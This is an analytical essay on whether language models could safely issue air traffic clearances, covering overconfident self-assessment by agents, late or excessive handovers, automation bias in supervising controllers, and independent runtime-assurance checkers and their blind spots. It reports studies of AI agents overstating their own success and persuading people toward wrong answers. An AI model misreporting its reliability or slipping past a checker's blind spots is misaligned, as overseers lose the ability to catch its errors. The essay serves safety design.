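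*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12 percent wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9 percent. So when one of the strongest public models didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

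Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers in only 4 percent of such cases, so a frontier model can be far more likely to abstain. But the next lowest rate, 8 percent, came from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question that is hard for it, so the rate means little without the number of right answers.

A new version of a model may decline to answer less often than the previous one. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 answers more factual questions than Mythos 5 did, and gets more right but also more wrong.

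Almost no one has measured calibration on air traffic tasks. The readback test by Chang and colleagues comes closest, but its models rated how serious a pilot's error was, not how likely their own judgement was to be wrong.

### Judging a finished task

Resolving an air traffic conflict is more like completing a task in several steps and judging whether the result works than like answering a quiz question. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this kind of judgement on 100 programming tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that the result was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

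| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. In these reviews, 72 percent of the failed solutions received an estimate of at least 70 percent. When the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead, the share fell to 45 percent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered the estimates for successful and failed solutions by about the same amount, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

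Asking several models wasn't a safeguard either. The three models predicted whether each task would succeed before the work began. They all agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones succeed at more programming tasks. That would narrow the gap even if their estimates stayed the same. But *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that agents overestimated their own results on average, and that reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning may help more with quiz questions. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141).

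*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence still helped to identify the riskier cases, even though it was consistently higher than the real success rate. An operator could use the agent's past results to correct its confidence estimates. An air traffic agent would also get quicker feedback than the reviewers in the programming study, because radar soon shows whether an aircraft is turning as instructed.

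### Storms and equipment failures

Using past results to correct a model's confidence figures works only while new cases resemble the old ones. In the earlier example, suppose the 99 percent figure is right, so 95 of the 9,500 instructions are wrong. Suppose also that the model issued 100 of the 9,500 during a thunderstorm and got 20 of those wrong. The other 75 errors are spread over 9,400 routine instructions, an error rate of 0.8 percent. The 99 percent figure is accurate overall, but the model also attached it to the storm instructions, only 80 percent of which were right.

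Unusual situations are the hardest test because the model has seen fewer of them and familiar patterns no longer apply. In a storm, pilots leave their planned routes, several ask to fly through the same gap in the weather, and a turn that would normally be safe may send an aircraft into a storm cell. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites earlier evidence that models judge their own answers less accurately when conditions change.

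Testers can check whether a model is overconfident in unusual conditions by measuring its calibration separately for storms, closed runways and radio failures. If the model's confidence implied one error in 100 instructions in one of these conditions but it made 20, the gap would be obvious. A simulator can provide many more storms for testing than a year of real traffic. Overconfidence is harder to detect in situations that nobody thought to test separately.

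Equipment failures can also give the model wrong information. If a radar feed freezes, the aircraft on it may look well separated, and a model that sees only the feed has no reason to doubt it. Even a model with a reason to doubt the feed might still rely on it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents could consult a specialised model that was worse than they were at astronomy questions, and they rarely declined its help.

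Some handovers from the model to a human controller should not depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary software can alert the controller when radar data stop updating, when storm cells enter the sector, or when more than a set number of aircraft are off their routes. Such rules cover only the problems their designers foresaw, but they still work when the model is confident and wrong.

### Handing over too often or too late

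A cautious model has drawbacks too. At 100 decisions an hour, a model that hands over 5 percent of them interrupts the controller every 12 minutes on average. One that hands over 20 percent does so every 3 minutes, and the controller might as well follow all the traffic. In a storm, the hard cases would arrive together, perhaps from several sectors at once. If the operator had cut staff because the model handled routine traffic well, there might not be enough controllers to take them.

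Falling confidence partway through a task is a poor signal for handing over control. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates during the programming tasks, its confidence fell in 97 percent of the tasks. If anything, it fell further on those the model completed successfully.

Handing over late is more dangerous. In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, three airliners were 195 seconds from losing separation, and the agent took about 55 seconds between checks. If its first two attempts had failed, about 85 seconds would have remained. That would be too late if a controller needed 60 seconds to understand the traffic and another 30 to give an instruction, hear the readback and see the aircraft respond. Handing over after one failed attempt would have left about 140 seconds. So the model needs a handover deadline based on the time remaining, even if it gives its next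 attempt a high chance of working.

The 60 seconds is a guess and could be much too low. When controllers change shifts, the incoming controller normally studies the traffic and gets a briefing before accepting responsibility. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* notes that someone who takes over under stress has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which may take longer than handling the situation without automation. For example, if the model has turned an aircraft off its route and was due to turn it back in two minutes, the controller sees the odd heading but not the planned turn back.

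*Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* describes an experiment in which eight participants monitored a fully automated air traffic system and took over when it failed. Asking them questions about the traffic during automation significantly reduced the peak in their workload just after the failure. The questions did not necessarily make their control safer or more efficient, though such a small study could easily miss a modest benefit. An operator would need to measure takeover times in its own sectors, in heavy traffic and after long quiet periods, before setting a deadline for the model.

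A handover would be less urgent if the model followed the NATS habit of leaving traffic so that it stays safe without further instructions. A controller who took over with BAW123 held below AEU666 could take two minutes to study the screen, but would have to act before understanding why if BAW123 were already climbing through AEU666's level.

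## Would a supervising person catch the model's mistakes?

Unlike a controller who takes over from a failing model, one who approves a model's clearances one after another usually doesn't know when something is wrong, because a wrong draft looks much like a right one. People who promise that "a person decides", and lawmakers who require human oversight, assume that the person will notice the wrong drafts.

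Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a detector fails to flag a conflict between flights BAW123 and AEU666, and a controller who would have spotted it unaided doesn't look. Automation bias can also cause commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. A controller might follow advice to approve a climb to flight level 350 while the radar shows AEU666 crossing at that level.

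### Students and controllers with a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the best-known experiment on both errors, which also appeared in a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched several gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

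The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

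The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. So people can rely too heavily on a machine even when they underrate it, and asking controllers whether they trust a tool may reveal little about whether they check it.

The aid did help overall. Students with it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right when the aid worked and about 6 more wrong when it failed. The aid was therefore worth having only if each added error did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error prevented. In air traffic control, a conflict that a detector misses could easily do more harm than that.

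Experienced controllers, who are better test subjects for this question than students, showed a similar pattern. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave them a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share more of the decisions. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was imperfect, however, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. One conflict isn't enough to estimate how often controllers would miss what a machine misses, but the result shows that professional training doesn't fully protect them from this effect.

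### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that supervising a machine is hard because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is therefore left with the hard part of the job, along with the new task of watching the machine.

People are bad at watching a display on which very little happens. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention to one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

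Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If a computer makes decisions because it makes them better and faster than a person, the operator can't check each one by working it out again, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

How far this applies to air traffic control depends on what the model proposes. A controller can check one climb against one crossing aircraft in a few seconds. A plan that adjusts the speeds and headings of eight aircraft is much harder to check, especially if each adjustment makes sense only because of the others. Bainbridge thought that a computer supervised by a person should use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. That is a better reason than familiarity for NATS instructors to grade an agent on "human-likeness".

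Skills also fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. The same could happen to controllers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example and notes that controllers with AI predictions no longer have to simulate flight paths in their heads. This saves effort, but simulating the paths is also how a controller would notice a bad clearance. One of the failures the framework lists is a resolution that solves one conflict and creates another, which is easy to approve if you haven't pictured where the aircraft will go next.

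Bainbridge's evidence came mostly from process plants, and much of the paper is reasoning rather than measurement. That reasoning implies that supervising a machine gets harder as the machine improves.

### A model ten times better

Suppose a model drafts 10,000 clearances and gets 100 wrong. A controller checks every draft and catches 90 percent of the errors, so 10 wrong clearances get through. The developer then releases a model that gets only 10 in 10,000 wrong. The controller, who now rarely sees an error, checks less carefully and catches only 30 percent, so 7 get through. The new model makes 90 percent fewer errors, but the number that get past the controller falls by only 30 percent.

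The table adds two more cases. All the figures are invented.

| Wrong drafts | Share the controller catches | Wrong clearances issued per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 300 | 30% | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |

If the controller's catch rate drops from 90 to 30 percent, the model has to become seven times as reliable to keep the system as safe as it was. If the model is only three times as reliable, the number of wrong clearances more than doubles. An operator could easily miss this if it measured the controller's catch rate with the old model and assumed the rate still applied to the new one. With the best model in the table, the operator would then expect one wrong clearance in 10,000 and get seven.

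The drop to 30 percent is a guess, because I don't know of any measurement of these catch rates for controllers supervising a language model. I still expect some drop, for two reasons. At 100 drafts an hour, the first model makes a mistake about once an hour and the better one about once every ten hours, so a controller might work a whole shift without seeing a mistake. The remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

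If one draft in 1,000 is wrong and a proper check takes 20 seconds, proper checking takes more than five and a half hours per error. A controller with other traffic to watch therefore has good reason to spend less time on each draft, so hurried checks aren't all due to laziness. But the rare wrong draft may be the one that matters most.

### Advice that can argue back

The aids in the older experiments gave short messages. A language model can also explain itself, answer objections and reassure the controller.

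Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people adjust to a model's record in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

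When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell which model to trust, and followed the always-wrong one 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. In another of the experiments, people followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

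Controllers know far more about traffic than these participants knew about the questions, which the researchers had chosen partly because people often got them wrong. But the result about feedback is worrying for air traffic control, because a clearance that failed to ensure separation looks like a success if the aircraft happen to stay apart. A supervisor could approve dozens of such clearances without learning that anything was wrong.

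Advice can also remove useful doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who received mostly wrong AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. An air traffic controller who is unsure can tell the pilot to stand by, but has less reason to do so when a plausible draft is already on the screen.

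The model's wording also affects how much people rely on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk that people rely on a confidently worded wrong answer by multiplying how often they rely on confidently worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, an old model, the result was about 7.5 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Japanese. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases would help a controller only if the model used them mainly when it was wrong.

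Explanations of the model's advice are of limited help in catching its mistakes. *Is That Clear?* reports that they can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), two kinds of explanation made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. With or without an explanation, their average confidence fell by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong.

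Sources seem to work better than explanations, because they can help people reject wrong answers. For example, a controller may believe the model when it writes "AEU666 has turned away, so level 350 is clear", because the explanation is fluent. But if the screen shows the radar track of AEU666 beside the draft, the controller can see that the aircraft is still flying straight.

Correcting the model also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. If approving a suggestion takes one key press and correcting it takes fifteen, that would therefore encourage controllers to approve it, even when they notice that something is slightly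 off.

### Experts and time pressure

Experiments on students and online workers may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The few studies that found bias under such realistic conditions had much weaker evidence of it.

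In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an image-analysis AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7 percent. Studies in other medical fields have found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

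The experts had a time limit for half of the images. This did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI and their errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that people in some other experiments relied less on automation when rushed, and wrong suggestions have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

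Controllers might miss more than 7 percent of a model's errors, because the pathologists had already judged each image without help and did not have to review hundreds of correct estimates before the first wrong one. At 100 drafts an hour, a controller has an average of 36 seconds for each, and the rest of the job has to fit into that time too. If an operator responded to the staff shortage by giving one controller three such sectors to supervise, the average would fall to 12 seconds.

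### Pilots who trusted too much, or too little

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots fly a simulated small aircraft from a mountain airport in conditions modelled on real accidents. One group could ask questions of a voice assistant that could look things up in aircraft manuals and other aviation documents. The assistant was based on Claude 3 Opus, a language model that is now very old. The other group had LISA, a program that compared live flight data with past accident reports and issued short warnings without being asked.

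On the first flight, the engine was losing power. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions a minute on take-off instead of at least 2,650. The pilots should have abandoned the take-off, but every pilot with the voice assistant took off and crashed, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight, the engine worked properly and the danger came from the choice of runway, the hot thin air and the surrounding mountains. All the pilots with LISA reached a safe height, compared with 36 percent of the others.

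Nine of the eleven pilots in the voice-assistant group didn't use the assistant on the second flight. The other two received wrong advice about flap settings, and both crashed. The advice would have been right for most training aircraft, so it matched what many pilots already believed. Arnold and colleagues describe how the advice dispelled a pilot's justified doubts, much as a deferential model might do for a controller.

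The experiment shows that people can rely on the same tool too much or too little. Most of the group had given up on the assistant after one flight, and the two who kept using it had no way to tell that this particular answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't show that language models are worse than other software at giving warnings, because LISA had live data and drew on reports of earlier accidents, while the assistant only answered questions, which a pilot in trouble had little time to ask.

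Experienced airline crews can also misjudge what their automation is doing. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the crew were making a visual approach because the radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which caused the autothrottle to stop maintaining the aircraft's speed. The pilot assumed it was still working. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted in time as the speed fell to more than 30 knots below the target of 137. When they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was less than 100 feet up and could no longer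 climb away.

The American investigators attributed the crew's poor monitoring of speed to their expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. They also criticised the complexity of the autothrottle and how Boeing's manuals and the airline's training described it. The airline had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible and gave them little chance to fly by hand on ordinary flights, so when the crew had to do what the automation usually did, they had had little practice at it for years. Overreliance was therefore one of several causes, and was partly a result of company policy.

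### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that they ought to take. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 46 percent, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice about that much weight on average, although 0.5 would usually be reasonable for independent advice given in good faith. The experts in their study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. The researchers treat this as an anchoring bias, meaning that people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. But nearly equal weight is close to the 0.5 benchmark the researchers cite, so on average the experts may have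 used the AI quite sensibly.

Controllers tend to reject proposals that differ from how they would have resolved the conflict themselves, according to Pham and colleagues. Developers have responded by training systems on controllers' past decisions, so that a controller who prefers changing heights to changing headings gets proposals to change heights. Such proposals are quicker to understand and check, but they may also copy the controllers' inefficient habits. Controllers could also be more likely to approve a wrong clearance without careful checking if its style is familiar. An operator should therefore not treat a high acceptance rate as evidence that the proposals are good.

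Rejecting a good draft is usually a much smaller mistake than approving a bad one. Suppose a controller reviews 10,000 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 9 of the wrong ones and about 100 of the right ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the controller's own clearances is dangerous, replacing those 100 good drafts adds only 0.1 dangerous clearances on average, though it also takes time. Urgent warnings are different, because ignoring a correct one can be fatal. One pilot in the simulator study deliberately ignored LISA's advice and later blamed the program for failing to prevent the accidents.

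Despite these problems, a person and a machine together can do better than either alone. In the earlier example, the better model would let through 10 wrong clearances in 10,000 without a supervisor, and so would a controller working alone who makes one error in 1,000. If the controller adds no new errors, the two together would let through seven, even though the controller misses most of the model's errors.

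The experimental results are more mixed. The students in Skitka's experiment did better with the aid than without it, but hardly better than the aid alone, which was right 88 times out of 100, even though they could see accurate gauges the whole time. Automation can also help by freeing attention. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, heavier traffic significantly reduced their ability to detect conflicts only when they had no automated help with routine tasks.

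### Remedies and the evidence for them

Simple remedies did not significantly reduce either kind of error in a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students. Some students worked alone, and others had a partner who shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and some had been told in training that they must check each one. The results are discouraging for any plan that relies on a second controller or an "Are you sure?" box.

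Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the standard training. They still followed more than 40 percent of them, and they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce as students with the standard training did.

A more demanding remedy is to have the controller decide before seeing the model's draft. *Is That Clear?* summarises research in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked those systems less. Wrong advice can still change people's minds after they have decided. It did so for some of the pathologists, who had judged every image before they saw the AI's estimate, and for some of Jones and colleagues' participants, who had answered every question before the model argued with them. Deciding first would also remove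 most of the time saved, since the controller would be doing the whole job. A compromise would be to hide the draft for one clearance in 20, chosen at random, and have software point out any disagreement between the controller and the model.

Feedback has stronger support, at least from the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Ordinary traffic provides little feedback, so an operator could replay each shift in a simulator with slower climbs and late pilot responses, and show the controllers which approved clearances would have led to a loss of separation. The controllers would then learn about the model's mistakes without a near-accident.

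An operator could also test supervisors by planting errors, as airport security does when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In air traffic control, making one draft in 100 deliberately wrong would give the controller about one error an hour to find. If the controller approved a planted error, a separate program would have to block it before it reached an aircraft.

Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling controllers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one immediately afterwards, might reduce this problem. Planting errors also measures controllers' catch rate, whether or not it keeps them alert. If they found 60 of 200 planted errors, the rate would be about 30 percent, give or take 6 points. With a model that was wrong once in 1,000 drafts, 200 natural errors would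 take about 2,000 hours of traffic to accumulate, and the ones that everybody missed might never be discovered. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the measured rate would be too high.

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. The investigators of the Asiana accident likewise recommended more manual flying. Controllers could work a sector without the model for an hour a day, or the model could handle some flights and leave the rest to the controller. The second arrangement keeps the controller involved all the time, but creates conflicts between aircraft handled by the controller and aircraft handled by the model.

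It is hard to say how much practice would be enough. Bainbridge proposed practice through hands-on control but didn't test it, and practice on a quiet afternoon may not prepare a controller to take over in a thunderstorm. Simulators can't reproduce a failure nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and expected the most reliable systems to need the largest investment in training. An organization that adopts a model mainly to save money on controllers may be reluctant to pay for that training.

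## Could an independent safety system contain the model's mistakes?

If a model makes mistakes and its supervisor misses many of them, engineers can also put a simpler program between the model and the aircraft to block unsafe commands. The model can then be as complicated as its developer likes, because safety depends mainly on the simpler program.

Fighter aircraft already carry a safety system that can override the pilot. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio, and at about the third shout a system called Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which means monitoring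 a controller during operation and overriding it when its commands would be unsafe. The controller could be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network.

### How the arrangement works

The best-known design is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. It has a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor, and a switch that decides which controller's command takes effect. Suppose BAW123 is at level 330 and wants to climb to 370, while AEU666 is crossing at 350. With a language model as the primary controller, a Simplex system would work roughly like this:

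1. The model proposes a climb to level 370.
2. The monitor predicts where both aircraft would go if the clearance went out.
3. It also predicts whether the backup could still keep them apart afterwards, for instance by stopping the climb at 340.
4. If both predictions are safe, the system sends the clearance. If not, it discards the clearance and uses the backup's instruction, such as staying at 330.
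5. The backup keeps control until some condition allows the model to resume, such as the two aircraft having passed each other.

The third step is necessary because a situation can be hopeless before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no driver could stop it. A car at distance d from the wall, with maximum braking a, can stop only if its speed v satisfies

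v² ≤ 2ad

With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 100 metres left, the limit is 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour. A monitor that waited until a collision was certain would act too late, so it has to keep the car below the limit for each distance. NATS instructors apply much the same idea when they require controllers to ensure separation, not merely maintain it.

The monitor doesn't need any information about how the primary controller works, so an operator could install a new model without verifying the monitor again, which is useful when developers release new language models every few months. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious, presenting runtime assurance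 as a supplement to confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it. They point out that its guarantees fail if the real system departs significantly from the equations used to predict its behavior.

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It lets developers use runtime assurance instead of proving a complex function safe at the design stage, but they must then show that the monitor, the backup and the switch meet the level of assurance a safety assessment requires. The standard covers systems on aircraft, so a control centre could copy the approach, but following it would not by itself secure approval.

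### The missing backup

Auto GCAS has a simple backup maneuver, because an F-16 heading for the ground can nearly always roll level and pull up. A car can brake, and although an airliner can't stop in midair, it can circle at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues list this circling among the safe states a backup can aim for.

A sector full of airliners is harder because the backup has to keep all of them apart at once. The obvious candidates are conventional programs such as Hawk and Falcon, but the NATS assessor failed both on safety. Recognising a bad clearance is easier than finding a good one, so a checker might be ready well before a backup. But blocking a bad clearance leaves the original conflict unresolved while the aircraft keep getting closer.

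A weak backup also limits what the model can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Simplex system for mobile robots stayed safe under injected faults, even with a primary controller that had learned by imitation. The paper also explains that Simplex can give the primary controller only as much freedom as the backup's certified safe region allows. If a backup could safely separate only 8 aircraft, the operator shouldn't let the model take on 15, even if the model handled them well, so much of the hoped-for gain in capacity would disappear.

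False alarms are another difficulty. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so the designers made it wait until less than about 1.5 seconds remained in which to act.

An air traffic checker couldn't wait that long, because crews need time to hear an instruction and airliners turn and climb slowly. It would have to block clearances based on less certain predictions. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 clearances are dangerous, and that the checker blocks all 10 along with 1 percent of the safe ones. About 100 of the 110 or so clearances it blocks would be safe. A controller who can override the checker would soon get used to doing so.

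### Letting the model rank safe solutions

Another design gives the model less opportunity to cause harm. Sharifi and colleagues describe earlier work in which controllers state their preferences in ordinary language, a conventional program finds ways to resolve the conflict, and the language model only filters or ranks them.

For instance, the program might find three safe solutions: hold BAW123 at level 340, turn AEU666 behind it, or slow one of them down. The controller types that AEU666 has a sick passenger and shouldn't lose time. The model ranks the first solution highest, and ordinary software turns that choice into a clearance. If the model misunderstands the request, AEU666 may take a longer route, but the aircraft stay apart. If the model defers to a mistaken controller, that would also do little harm, since every option on the list is safe.

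This works only if the controller's statements affect the ranking and not the conflict calculation. If the controller wrongly says that AEU666 has turned away, and the model passes this to the program as a fact, the program will produce "safe" solutions for traffic that doesn't exist. Positions should therefore come from surveillance data.

The design also loses some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive. When a pilot reports smoke and wants to land immediately, the best response may not be on the list. The model could recognise this and call a controller, but it couldn't invent its own response.

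### One in a million, or one in 10,000

Suppose one in every 1,000 clearances a model issues is dangerous, and a checker misses one in every 1,000 dangerous clearances. If the two fail independently, one clearance in a million is dangerous and gets through. At 100 clearances an hour, that is one every 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that the checker can't detect a tenth of the model's errors at all, though it still catches 999 in 1,000 of the others. The share that gets through is

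0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which means one dangerous clearance every 100 hours. The system is a hundred times worse than the simple multiplication suggested. All the figures here are invented, but they show where improvements would help most.

| Model's errors that the checker can't detect | Checker's misses among the rest | Dangerous clearances that get through |
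|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |

Finding and closing the checker's blind spots makes a large difference, whereas there is almost no benefit to perfecting it on errors it can already detect. A new model may make different kinds of errors from the old one, so an operator that replaced the model would have to measure the blind spots again, even if the checker hadn't changed.

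A checker that only compares flight paths would miss some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model plans "climb flight level 350 after RIVER" and the checker approves it, but the spoken clearance leaves out "after RIVER". The pilot then climbs at once, into traffic the condition was meant to avoid. To prevent this, either the checker has to examine the words actually transmitted, or ordinary software has to generate them from the approved command. The second option is safer, but it leaves the language model with little to do on the radio.

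The model might also address the wrong aircraft. If a climb instruction meant for BAW123 goes to BAW132, the checker may correctly find that BAW132 can climb safely. BAW132 then climbs for no reason, and BAW123 stays on the course that needed changing. A made-up altimeter setting would also get through, because it isn't an instruction to change course or level.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks for self-driving cars focus on matters such as collisions and whether the car can carry out a manoeuvre, and less on whether a command will later take the car into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its journey. Similarly, in air traffic control, a heading could be clear of other aircraft and still lead into a thunderstorm.

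Sometimes the model fails to issue a necessary instruction, as when the models in the Bay Area experiment answered "Roger" instead of handing the flight over. A checker that examines only proposed clearances would miss this mistake, so the system also needs a monitor that watches the traffic itself.

The model and the checker can fail together if they rely on the same data. If the radar picture freezes, the model may propose a bad clearance and the checker may approve it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for missing or outdated sensor data. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

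### Conflict alerts and collision avoidance

Air traffic control already has safety nets, independent systems that warn or act when normal control has failed. On the ground, short-term conflict alert uses radar tracks to predict when two aircraft will come too close, and warns the controller. In the air, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It first announces "traffic, traffic" and then, if the danger continues, tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

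TCAS works without any equipment on the ground, so a failure at a control centre doesn't disable it. But it isn't completely independent of radar, because both usually get an aircraft's height from its transponder, and an error in that height would affect both.

TCAS also gives no climb or descend instructions close to the ground, so it couldn't direct the airliner away from the helicopter near Reagan National Airport in January 2025. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is "extremely successful but also very rigid", and that it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s. Its successor, ACAS X, should give fewer false alarms, and developers have tested it in millions of simulated near misses. ACAS X uses tables that computers calculated in advance, not a language model.

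Planners may not use TCAS to make up for weak control. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, a state can't consider whether aircraft carry such equipment when it decides whether an area needs air traffic services. Controllers must also separate aircraft in the same way whether or not the aircraft have TCAS. Under Eurocontrol's guidance, planners should similarly ignore conflict alerts when working out how many aircraft a sector can handle.

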